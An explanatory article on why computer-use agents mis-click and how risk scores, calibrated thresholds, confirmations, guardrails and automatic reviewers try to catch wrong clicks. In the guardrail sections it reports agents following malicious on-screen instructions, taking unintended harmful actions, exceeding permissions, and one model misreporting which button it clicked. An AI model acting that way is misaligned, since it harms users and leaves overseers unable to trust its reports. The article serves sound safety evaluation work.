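For tiny checkboxes and icons, Anthropic suggests using keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key, which moves from one control to the next. Shortcuts can also replace awkward mouse movements in dropdown menus and scroll bars. However, shortcuts work only where the application supports them, and a model may not have learned those of an unusual program.

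An agent that navigates by keyboard can also select the wrong control. Suppose "Review details" is four presses of Tab away and "Pay now" is five. If the agent miscounts, or the page starts from a different control, pressing Enter may pay the invoice. Unlike a misplaced mouse click, a miscount cannot land in the gap between the buttons. The same problem can occur if the developer's software ignores the repeat count that Claude can include in a command, because a request for four presses of Tab will then produce only one.

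An agent can reduce this risk by taking a screenshot before it presses Enter. This works only if the page clearly highlights the selected control, and many pages do not. A shortcut for a specific command, such as saving a file, avoids the counting problem.

### Larger targets and clearer instructions

Anthropic also advises developers to enlarge the targets, for example by zooming in the browser or changing the display's scaling. It reports that even a modest increase improves reliability disproportionately. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's horizontal and vertical errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, and that enlarging the target doesn't change these errors.

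| Size of a square target | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 47% |
| 24 pixels | 75% |
| 32 pixels | 91% |

Browser zoom enlarges controls and widens the gaps between them, so a slightly misplaced click is less likely to land on the neighbouring button. But less of the page fits on the screen, so the agent has to scroll more. Zoom also doesn't help when the model chooses the wrong button, such as "Pay now" instead of "Review details".

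When a model chooses the wrong control, Anthropic suggests more specific instructions, such as "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right". This example keeps the target's name and adds a position, without mentioning a second control that the model might click by mistake. The GUI-Perturbed results don't necessarily conflict with this advice, because the models did much worse when a landmark replaced the target's name.

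Anthropic found no consistent gains in internal tests of two popular techniques, splitting the screenshot into tiles sent separately and drawing a coordinate grid over it. The grid had also failed for one of the users interviewed about agents' mistakes. Anthropic has not published the scores and notes that results may vary. The tiling result is compatible with ReClick's success because ReClick keeps the full screenshot and compares the answers from its crops, whereas a model given only one tile may miss a better match in another.

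## Can an agent tell when its click is likely to miss?

Models miss some targets even with better training and a second look. An agent could avoid some of the damage if its software gave each proposed click a risk score, executed the low-risk clicks and deferred the rest to a person or a stronger model.

A risk score is useful only if it tends to be higher for misses than for hits. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen miss has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen hit. The AUROC is 1 if every miss scores higher than every hit, and about 0.5 if the scores are assigned at random.

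### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model, but many models overstate their confidence. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, compared three models' confidence with their accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. They grouped the clicks by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Each model's average gap was between 48 and 63 percentage points.

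HyperClick trains the model to state a confidence with every click and rewards it for matching a target value. That value is 1 at the centre of the correct element, falls towards the edges and is 0 outside. With this training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell to 25 points. The target value may cause part of the remaining gap, because a click just inside the middle of a button's left edge is certain to hit but has a target of only about 0.14. The stated confidence is therefore more useful for ranking clicks than as a probability.

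The reward also has to cover more than the match between confidence and target value. When the researchers rewarded only that match, the model learned to make wrong clicks and report a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

### Sampling ten clicks

A model that gives the same answer every time may be more reliable than one whose answers scatter. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, turned this idea into a risk score in February 2026. It needs only the model's answers, not its internal workings:

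1. The model answers the same instruction ten times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. The software divides the screen into patches 14 pixels square and counts the clicks in each.
3. It drops any patch with no more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest one, then joins neighbouring patches into regions.
4. It gives each region a density, *S*, which is the average share of the clicks per patch, and combines three measures of how divided the regions are.

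The combined score is:

$$U = 0.6\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right) + 0.2\left(-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right) + 0.2\left(1-\frac{S_1-S_2}{S_1}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of regions, *p<sub>i</sub>* is region *i*'s density as a share of the total, and *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the two highest densities. The first two terms rise when the clicks are spread over several regions, and the last rises when the top two regions have nearly equal densities. If only one region remains, the last bracket becomes 1 − *S*<sub>1</sub>, with a minimum of 0.1.

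Suppose the ten clicks on the invoice page fall on "Review details" and "Pay now", with all the clicks on each button in a single patch. Counting the middle term as 0 when one region remains, the scores are:

| Clicks on "Review details" | Clicks on "Pay now" | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

The jump between the second and third rows comes from the 30% rule, which discards the two clicks on "Pay now" as noise. In the experiments, the click to be judged was picked at random from the ten. With an 8–2 split, it therefore had a 20% chance of being on "Pay now", but the software would rate it as nearly safe. A developer could reduce this risk by always clicking in the largest region.

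Across six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for a version of GUI-Actor. Four of the models also provided token probabilities, and for all four the score had a higher AUROC than the average token probability, though only slightly for GTA1-7B (0.63 against 0.61). In tests on one model, ten samples worked better than five, and fifteen were little better than ten.

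### Choosing the threshold

A risk score of 0.3 has no obvious meaning, so the developer has to find out which scores are low enough to accept. SafeGround does this with a calibration set, a collection of clicks for which people have already marked the correct target. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong clicks among those the software accepts. On the calibration set, the observed rate at threshold *τ* is:

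$$\text{FDR}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau \text{ and click } i \text{ misses}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau]}$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the risk score of click *i*. Suppose the set has 1,000 clicks, 700 of them score below the threshold, and 14 of those 700 are wrong. The observed rate is 14/700, or 2%.

That does not establish that the long-run rate is 2%, because the 14 could be a lucky draw. SafeGround therefore calculates the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

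$$\text{FDR}^{+}(\tau) = \max\{R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le X) \ge \delta\}$$

*X* is the number of wrong clicks among *n* accepted ones, and Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of wrong clicks among *n* independent ones that each go wrong with probability *R*. The researchers set *δ* to 0.05. With 14 wrong clicks in 700, the upper bound is about 3.1%, so this threshold would satisfy a limit of 3.5% but not one of 2%. A 2% limit would allow at most 7 wrong clicks in 700.

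SafeGround picks the highest threshold whose upper bound is within the developer's limit, *α*. The stated guarantee is:

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{miss} \mid u \le \hat{\tau}) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a threshold at which no more than a share *α* of accepted clicks miss in the long run. This guarantee depends on future clicks coming from the same mix of screens, instructions and model behaviour as the calibration set, so a threshold calibrated on office software has no guarantee on a shop's checkout page.

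The proof also has a gap, because it covers one fixed threshold, while the procedure tries every possible threshold on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that passes. With many tries, a threshold can pass by luck, and a stricter method would correct for this. In the experiments, the average error rate across 100 random splits of the data stayed below the limit.

Deferral can interrupt users needlessly even when the guarantee holds. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration clicks were misses, the software in the example would stop 86 of them but also defer 214 correct clicks. In a task with 40 clicks, a user who handled every deferral would be interrupted about 12 times. The proportion of needless interruptions grows as models improve. If a model misses 20 clicks in 1,000 and the software defers 100, at least 80 of those deferrals are false alarms.

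### Results on ScreenSpot-Pro

On ScreenSpot-Pro, SafeGround could only meet limits much looser than 2%. The lowest limit that Wang and colleagues report for the full system is 34%, and for GTA1-7B no threshold met a limit below 46%. These models miss about half the targets in the test, and some misses have risk scores as low as those of correct clicks, so no threshold can separate the two.

The method was more useful for dividing work between models. When the software passed doubtful clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, which hit 53.3% of the targets on its own, most of the combinations did better than either model alone. The table shows each model's best result.

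| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with deferral | Limit on wrong accepted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% | 34% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 55.2% | 34% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 54.7% | 38% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 53.1% | 46% |

The limit applies only to the clicks the smaller model makes itself, not to those it defers to Gemini. This is why the best system missed 41% of all targets despite a limit of 34%. A developer who wants a limit on the whole system would have to calibrate both models together.

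Holo1.5-7B and GTA1-7B are far less accurate than current leading models. Given enough calibration data, a model that misses 7% of these targets would meet a 10% limit without deferring anything. No one has tested whether SafeGround could bring such a model below 1%.

### Doubt about the hundreds digit

Sampling ten answers per click would require about 870 answers for the roughly 87 clicks that Claude Opus 4.7 makes in a long OSWorld 2.0 task. In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a score that needs only the original answer, because it uses the probabilities the model assigned to each digit as it wrote the coordinates.

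Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible digits. It is 0 if the model is certain and about 2.3 if all ten digits are equally likely. Place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE) averages the entropies but gives each digit a weight equal to its place value:

$$\text{PACE} = -\frac{\sum_k v_k H_k}{\sum_k v_k}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_d p_k(d)\log p_k(d)$$

The probability of token *d* at position *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>*(*d*), and the weight *v<sub>k</sub>* is 100 for the hundreds digit, 10 for the tens and 1 for the units. Because of the minus sign in front, higher values mean greater confidence.

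In the earlier 512 example, one model is split 60–40 over the hundreds digit and the other over the units digit. The uncertain digit has an entropy of 0.67 for both models, so the plain average over the three digits is also the same, at 0.22. PACE is −0.61 for the model that might miss by 100 pixels and −0.006 for the one that might miss by a single pixel.

Two real clicks by the open model EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show the same contrast. Nearly all the model's doubt was about the units digit in the correct click and about the hundreds digit in the wrong one. A plain average rated the correct click as more doubtful, while PACE rated the wrong one as more doubtful. When asked, the model gave both clicks a 98% chance of being right.

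The table compares AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for three open models.

| Risk score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the click is right | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 2 |
| SafeGround's combined score | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 | 10 |
| Digit entropy, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 1 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 | 1 |

Most of PACE's advantage over sampling comes from looking only at the coordinate digits. Weighting those digits by place value adds just 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC, though on ScreenSpot-V2 it raised the average AUROC of eight models by 0.066.

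The lower digits still help predict small errors. Among clicks that fell in the same 100-unit square as the target's centre, EvoCUA-8B's uncertainty about the tens digit predicted misses better (AUROC 0.81) than its uncertainty about the hundreds digit (0.75). PACE also has the same round-number problem as the distance-aware training losses, because a model that splits its probability between 499 and 500 appears uncertain about the hundreds digit.

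Deferring the 10% of clicks with the lowest PACE values would have stopped 37% of EvoCUA-8B's misses on ScreenSpot-V2, and deferring the lowest 30% would have stopped 72%.

PACE works only if the model writes each digit as a separate token on a fixed grid, such as 1000 by 1000. It ranks clicks but does not estimate the probability of a miss. SafeGround's calibration method does not depend on how the score is calculated, so a developer could use it to set a threshold for PACE, though no published result appears to combine the two.

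### Detecting a miss and judging how bad it is

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, June 2026) compared 27 risk scores across 16 combinations of four open models and four sets of screenshots. Scores based on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, detected misses best in 13 of the 16. Most of these winning scores came from a small classifier trained to predict misses from the hidden states. Such a classifier requires labelled clicks and full access to the model.

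The researchers also tested whether the scores were higher for worse misses. They measured how bad a miss was by its distance from the target's centre, relative to the target's size:

$$d = \frac{\lVert c - c^{*} \rVert}{\sqrt{w\,h}}$$

where *c* is the click, *c*\* is the centre of the target, and *w* and *h* are the target's width and height. The score that was best at detecting misses was also best at ranking them by this measure in only 2 of the 16 combinations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, a hidden-state classifier detected misses best, but a score that combined token probabilities with agreement between samples ranked them best.

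A developer who wants to defer every doubtful click should therefore choose a different score from one who accepts near misses and only wants to stop clicks that would land far from the target.

If a score is calibrated, about 10% of the clicks it rates as 10% likely to miss do miss. A score can rank every miss above every hit and still be badly calibrated, for instance by giving 1% to the hits and 2% to the misses. Ranking is enough for deferring the riskiest tenth of clicks, but a developer needs calibrated probabilities to judge whether the expected loss from a click justifies asking someone. On OSWorld-G, several hidden-state scores had calibration errors above 0.40, but the score that best detected misses never did.

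### Commercial models

Developers who use a commercial model through an API cannot use PACE or the hidden-state classifiers. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Anthropic had never offered them and Google had disabled them for Gemini 3. None of the three companies exposed hidden states. These developers can still sample the model several times, ask it how confident it is, or check whether the click moves when the instruction or image changes slightly.

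These scores predicted misses moderately well on ScreenSpot-Pro. The best AUROC out of eight methods was 0.74 for GPT-5.4, 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement between samples worked best for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and asking the model worked best for Gemini.

Gemini's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 on ScreenSpot-V2, the highest in the study, but this may partly reflect badly formatted answers rather than doubt about where to click. Gemini hit only 45% of the targets in that easy test, left out its confidence in about half of its answers and mixed two coordinate formats in about a tenth.

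Results on open models are a poor guide to results on commercial models. When Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight methods on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and on each commercial model, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A developer would have to retest the methods on the model they plan to use.

Another option is to score the whole task instead of each click. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that dropping the 10% of task attempts with the lowest confidence raised accuracy among the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. But a score that is available only after the attempt ends can't stop a payment made halfway through.

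### Confident mistakes

All of these scores can fail when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten samples land on "Pay now", SafeGround gives the click its lowest risk score, 0.02, even if that is the wrong button. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed more than half the targets, yet agreement between its samples predicted misses no better than chance (AUROC 0.505), probably because the samples barely varied. Token probabilities predicted the misses much better (AUROC 0.80). Wang and colleagues warn that their method is less informative for models whose samples vary little.

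PACE also has confident failures. UI-TARS-7B-DPO's most confident 5% of clicks were only 40.5% accurate, compared with 63.5% for its most confident 20%. The top 5% is a small group, but those are the clicks a cautious developer would choose to execute without checking.

Asking another model may not help, because different models often click the same distractor. In the ConClick study, Zhang and colleagues also examined some of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong clicks and found that the model's attention did not consistently favour the target over the distractor. In those cases, its internal signals may give little warning of the mistake.

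### After a software update

A threshold becomes less reliable the more the agent's later screens differ from those in the calibration set. A redesign can move a button, shrink it or place a similar one beside it. The proportion of wrong clicks among the accepted ones may then rise, for example from 2% to 5%, and the software will keep accepting them because it receives no feedback on which ones were wrong. A new version of the model can cause the same problem.

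No study appears to have measured how a calibrated threshold performs before and after a real update, but smaller mismatches already affect results. Kumar and colleagues used calibration data to draw a circle around each click that should contain the target's centre a chosen share of the time. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles meant to contain the centre 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time, even though the calibration and test clicks came from the same benchmark. For the open models on that benchmark, a 90% success rate required circles with a radius of at least 833 pixels, which would cover much of an ordinary screen.

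Li and colleagues recommend monitoring each application and recalculating the calibration data when conditions change. In practice, someone would have to keep checking a random sample of accepted clicks, since the deferred clicks provide no information about errors among the accepted ones.

### Distance is not harm

Like the GUI-G² reward, the benchmark's distance measure can rate a more dangerous miss as less serious. On the invoice page, the click on "Pay now" at (604, 742) has a *d* of 1.3, while a click on blank space at (510, 300) has a *d* of 6.2. A score that ranked misses perfectly by distance would therefore give the payment a lower risk than the click on blank space.

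The false discovery rate, like click-point accuracy, doesn't account for what a wrong click hits. It is also an average over all accepted clicks, so the error rate on checkout pages can be much higher than the average if those pages make up a small part of the calibration set.

Some of the 14 wrong clicks in the worked example may not be mistakes, because a click outside the target's box on a website can still do what the instruction asked. A threshold based on boxes would make an agent on such sites defer more often than it needs to. The reverse error, in which a click inside the box does nothing, is rarer. Yuan and colleagues found that in Gitea, 2.6% of targets had boxes in which at least a tenth of the area did nothing when clicked.

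SafeGround's mathematics would work equally well with a different definition of "wrong". A developer could execute the calibration clicks in a test copy of an application, as Yuan and colleagues did, and count as wrong only those that would have paid, sent or deleted something without the user's request. But such clicks are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that they make up no more than one in 1,000 accepted clicks would take 2,995 accepted calibration clicks, none of them wrong in this sense.

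## What can stop a wrong click before it takes effect?

A model can be confident and still wrong, so a low risk score does not make a click safe. Other safeguards depend on what the click would do. The most common is a confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it.

### Asking the user first

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before taking actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to delete every email with a certain label. The model selects the emails, tells the user it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed.

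OpenAI tested whether the model asked for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It reported an average recall of 92%, meaning that the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. This figure does not measure how often the model asked unnecessarily, or how often users would have noticed a mistake when asked.

OpenAI also reports that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%, but it does not explain how it calculated this figure. A simple model shows what the figure would require:

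$$\text{risk reduction} = s \times r \times u$$

Here *s* is the share of harmful mistakes made through actions the agent recognises as needing approval, *r* is the share of those actions for which it asks for approval, and *u* is the share of those requests in which the user spots the mistake. If *r* is 92%, a 90% reduction requires *s* × *u* to be about 98%. The agent would have to recognise the action as risky in almost every harmful mistake, and users would have to catch almost all of those mistakes. That is plausible when an email visibly names the wrong recipient, as in one of Operator's baseline errors, but much less plausible for a mis-click.

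Operator also refused some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. In a test with artificial examples, it did so in 94% of the relevant cases. On sensitive sites such as email services, it used a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Refusing a task protects against mis-clicks because the agent never reaches the button. Watch mode is weaker because a user who sees the pointer land on "Pay now" may not have time to react.

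### Current confirmation rules

OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test in May 2025, when it gave Operator a newer model. The new model requested confirmation in 94% of cases overall and in every financial transaction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a platform policy for high-risk actions, to which developers can add their own confirmation policy. The model receives these policies as written instructions, so OpenAI can change them without retraining it. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on confirming financial transactions, 0.98 on high-stakes communication and 0.94 on confirmations in general. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 0.94 on the general test.

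According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps without asking but waits for the user on consequential decisions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the model can ask a question and continue work that does not depend on the answer.

Anthropic's computer use tool gives developers more say over which actions need approval. The developer's program carries out every command, so it can hold any of them until a person approves. Anthropic's development kit can also call an approval function that the developer supplies. How well users are protected therefore depends partly on which actions each developer decides to check.

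### Submissions the agent does not recognise

All of these rules are especially weak against mis-clicks, because the agent asks for confirmation only when it predicts that its next action will submit something. On the invoice page, an agent aiming at "Review details" predicts that the click will open a page of information, so it doesn't ask. If the click lands on "Pay now", the payment starts without confirmation.

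This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than experiment, as no published test appears to measure how often confirmations stop mis-clicks. OpenAI's tests measure whether the model asks for confirmation before an action that the task requires, so a model could score 100% without ever catching a mis-click.

Xu's timing experiment supports the argument indirectly. Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order" after clicking a different window, so a model's account of its click can reflect what it intended rather than what it hit. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Visual Confused Deputy* that an agent's check on its own click is circular, because the check relies on the same perception that misplaced the click, but they do not test this directly.

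The weakness also affects confirmations that the agent requests. An agent might try to select the emails labelled "Newsletters", mis-click and select those under another label, and then ask, "I've selected the newsletters. Should I delete them?" The question describes the emails the agent meant to select. A user who reads only the question will approve the wrong deletion, but one who also looks at the screen may notice the error. Even if the user correctly approves archiving some emails, the agent's final click can land on "Delete" instead of "Archive".

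*Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes that an agent estimate whether each action is reversible, carry out reversible actions immediately and re-examine irreversible ones before carrying them out. This method would have a similar gap if the agent based its estimate on the button it thinks it is pressing, because it would rate a click meant for "Review details" as reversible wherever the click landed.

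Their proposed training method could be more useful. The agent records the real effect of each action, and training penalises wrong actions more heavily if they are irreversible. A model trained this way might learn to keep its clicks away from "Pay now", which the distance-based rewards described earlier cannot train it to do. The disclosure reports no results for this method.

### Checking the element under the pointer

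If the problem is that the agent does not know what it is about to press, the software can find out. Browsers have a built-in function that returns the element at a given point on the page, and the main desktop systems offer similar functions for screen readers. A check based on them would work as follows:

1. The model gives its coordinates and names the target in words. Gemini's "intent" field and the sentence that Claude writes before a click could both serve this purpose.
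2. Immediately before clicking, the software looks up the element at that point on the real screen.
3. The software compares the element's name and type with the stated target.
4. It also checks whether the element could commit the user to something, for example by submitting a form or deleting a file.

The table shows how the software might respond on the invoice page.

| Stated target | Element under the pointer | Could it commit the user? | Response |
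|---|---|---|---|
| "Review details" | "Review details" | no | click |
| "Review details" | a help link | no | take a new screenshot and let the model try again |
| "Review details" | "Pay now" | yes | block the click or ask the user |
| "Pay now" | "Pay now" | yes | ask the user, unless they have already approved this payment |

The second and third rows depend on the software detecting that the element differs from the stated target. A stricter rule would require approval for any committing element under the pointer, even if it matches the stated target. This would also protect against accurate clicks on a target the model chose wrongly.

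The lookup has to use the live page, because a check on the original screenshot would miss a window that opened later. The live check would also catch errors in scaling coordinates, if it runs after the program converts them to screen pixels.

Looking up the name of the clicked element would miss some mistakes. When a page has several "Delete" links, the software would also have to compare the text around each one. A button marked "Continue" may place an order even though its label doesn't mention one. The lookup also fails in canvases and remote-desktop windows. The software could treat every click there as doubtful, but that would make some programs almost unusable.

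After a click on a website, an agent's browser could still hold any request that would change data on the server, like the test browser that Yuan and colleagues used. It could then ask the user whether to send the request. This would catch a payment triggered by a button with a misleading label, because the browser would still have to send a request. But it would also delay harmless requests, such as adding an item to a cart, and it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a file on the user's own computer.

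These designs follow from how browsers and desktop systems work, but no published experiment appears to measure how many harmful mis-clicks they would prevent. The closest experiments test guardrails, which are programs that inspect an agent's proposed actions and can block them.

### Judging the button and the reasoning separately

The guardrail that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 runs outside the agent and intercepts every click. A small AI model with 120 million parameters uses two channels to process the screenshot, the click's coordinates and the agent's written reasoning.

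The image channel crops a 100 by 100 pixel square around the click and converts it into a vector. It compares this vector with those of reference pictures of permitted and restricted buttons, and classifies the click by the closest match. The text channel checks the model's reasoning in the same way against descriptions of safe actions, such as "save the current document to disk", and dangerous ones, such as permanently deleting all files. In the basic design, the guardrail blocks the click if either channel gives a warning.

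The researchers tested it on 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks on each.

| Version | Wrong clicks blocked | Correct clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Image channel alone | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Image channel, with text able to add a block | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Block only if both channels agree | 69.9% | 71.5% |

The best version of the guardrail blocked about 682 of the 780 wrong clicks and about 29 of the 260 correct ones. But three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, a much higher share than in normal use. If an agent made 1,000 clicks and 20 were wrong, the guardrail would, at the same rates, block 17 wrong clicks and 110 correct ones, so 87% of its blocks would be false alarms. In a task with 40 clicks, it would interrupt the agent needlessly four or five times.

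The simulated errors may also have been easier to detect than real ones. The paper attributes the weakest results to small toolbar icons that resemble randomly chosen parts of the screen, which suggests the simulated wrong clicks were placed at random. Real mis-clicks mostly land on other elements, often icons that look much like the target.

Another test covered 20 cases with plain grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" or "Run". Ten of the cases were dangerous. The image channel detected none of them because all the buttons looked harmless, and the text channel detected all ten. However, the reasoning in those cases stated the danger openly, as in "Sending stolen API keys to external server".

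A mis-click would leave no such sign in the text. If an agent writes that it will open the invoice details and then hits a grey "Pay now" button, the image channel receives a harmless-looking button and the text channel receives a harmless sentence, so both would probably let the click through. The guardrail checks each input for danger, but not whether the two describe the same thing. In a staged security dashboard, it did stop clicks where the agent's reasoning named a routine button but the coordinates hit an administrator's button, but only because the administrator's button had conspicuous warning colours. A green "Pay now" button might even resemble one of the reference pictures of safe buttons.

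Liu and colleagues report a similar limitation in 13 scenarios based on an existing safety test. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions, but only one was a real mismatch between intention and target, a click on "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". It caught the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. It also blocked two of the six safe actions, a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had requested. The researchers conclude that checking only a picture of the button cannot prevent such false alarms, and suggest using the rest of the screen or asking a person.

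Matching words directly to pictures of buttons may need a better model. In a test with four cases, comparing images with the reference pictures got all four right, while comparing text with them got three right. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to training on ordinary image captions rather than descriptions of interfaces. Software can avoid this problem by looking up the element's name through the browser and comparing text with text.

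### Judging whether an action fits the task

A broader approach compares each action with the user's request. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a benchmark called MisActBench to test this. It contains 2,264 steps from 558 agent runs, and human annotators labelled each step as aligned with the user's request or misaligned. The 1,000 misaligned steps fall into three groups:

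- 562 in which the agent followed malicious instructions on the screen
- 210 in which it did unintended harm without any attack
- 228 that were harmless but irrelevant to the task

The second group is closest to mis-clicks, but its examples are artificial. Harmful mistakes were too rare in ordinary runs to collect many, so the researchers had a language model pick one of 13 kinds of harm, such as deleting a file, and insert it at a plausible point in a successful run. In one example, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video, as the user asked, and then deletes the video. The agent deletes the video deliberately, whereas in a mis-click it fails to carry out a step it planned correctly. The annotation process also removed clicks on empty regions.

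Ning and colleagues' guardrail, DeAction, checks each action in two stages. A quick check approves actions that clearly serve the task. For the rest, a language model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the outcome and decides whether the action fits the request. If the model rejects the action, the agent receives an explanation and can propose another, up to three times.

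DeAction does not use the agent's reasoning, so an innocent explanation cannot affect its result. On the invoice page, it would have to judge the click on "Pay now" from the screenshot, the coordinates and the request. This makes it better suited to mis-clicks than a system that relies on the agent's stated intention. The table compares its results on MisActBench with those of an earlier method, InferAct. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

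| Method and model | Misaligned actions flagged | Share of flags that were right | Aligned actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | 89.9% | about 7% |
| InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 48.4% | about 81% |

InferAct caught nearly every misaligned action because it flagged most actions. DeAction was far more selective, but its 89.9% precision depends on the high share of misaligned steps in its test, which was 44%. If only 2% of steps were misaligned, the same error rates would produce about four false alarms for every correct alarm.

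In a separate breakdown by category, DeAction flagged 73.8% of the harmful unintended actions, compared with 89.9% of the actions that followed malicious instructions. An attack often leaves suspicious text on the screen, but an agent's own mistake may not.

When Ning and colleagues ran three agents on ordinary OSWorld tasks, the DeAction guardrail flagged 15.9% of steps. Some of these may have been irrelevant detours, but many were probably false alarms, since nobody was attacking the agents. The agents still completed about as many tasks as in their published results without the guardrail. The completion rate went from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's agent, and from 39.0% to 39.6% for OpenCUA-72B. False alarms may have done little damage because the agent could revise its action and carry on.

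DeAction can also misidentify what a click will hit, which is the kind of error it should catch. In LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, an agent correctly clicked the "Slide" menu at (339, 76), but the guardrail placed those coordinates on the "Window" menu and flagged the click as misaligned. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because a guardrail that mistook a click on "Pay now" for one on "Review details" would approve the payment. Looking up the element through the browser would prevent such errors, and the language model would only have to judge whether the action makes sense.

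### Automatic review

OpenAI has introduced a reviewing agent in Codex that replaces some human approvals. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. When an action needs to go beyond those limits, the reviewer considers the user's intent, the security rules and the likely effect, then approves or denies it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data or doing something irreversible without permission.

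OpenAI has also tested automatic review on computer use. It chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often the agent caused an outcome it should have avoided.

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Review removed about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes and 25% of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra without review did better than Sol with it, so changing the model had a larger effect than adding the reviewer. Astra's remaining failures may be harder to recognise, but a difference of only 0.6 percentage points could also be chance unless the test was very large.

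These rates measure harmful actions, not mis-clicks specifically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls as examples of what it tested for in browsing and workplace settings. Better judgement about what the user has authorised could account for most of the improvement. The rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because OpenAI chose difficult tasks and ran the comparison without the confirmations that its users normally get.

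The reviewer can only stop actions that reach it. In the Codex sandbox, a command that tries to use the network needs permission, whatever the agent meant it to do. A web page has no such boundary between "Review details" and "Pay now". According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the reviewer does not check actions that the current rules already allow. It can review access to a new website, but requests to control a new application still go to the user. The benchmark results show that review prevents some harm in computer-use tasks, but permission to use a site or application does not mean that each click inside it is safe.

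### Delay and approval fatigue

The checks differ greatly in speed. Liu and colleagues' guardrail took about 14 milliseconds per click on a powerful data-centre processor, or around half a second over 40 clicks. DeAction added an average of 7.2 seconds per step, about a quarter of the total time, which would come to almost five minutes over 40 steps. Its quick check took 3.2 seconds and was enough on its own for 45% of actions.

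A slow check also gives the screen more time to change. In Xu's experiment, the agent acted an average of 6.5 seconds after its screenshot. A check that adds 7.2 seconds would more than double the time in which a banner can move the button. Waiting for a person's approval can take much longer. After any approval, the software should therefore look up the element again, recheck details such as the price, and ask again if any of these have changed.

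Frequent approval requests can also make people less careful. Trębacz and colleagues observed that some Codex users turned off the restrictions to avoid interruptions, while others approved commands they didn't fully understand. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Robb, the reviewer whose agent accepted an offer for his keyboard, had likewise given a broader permission than he realised.

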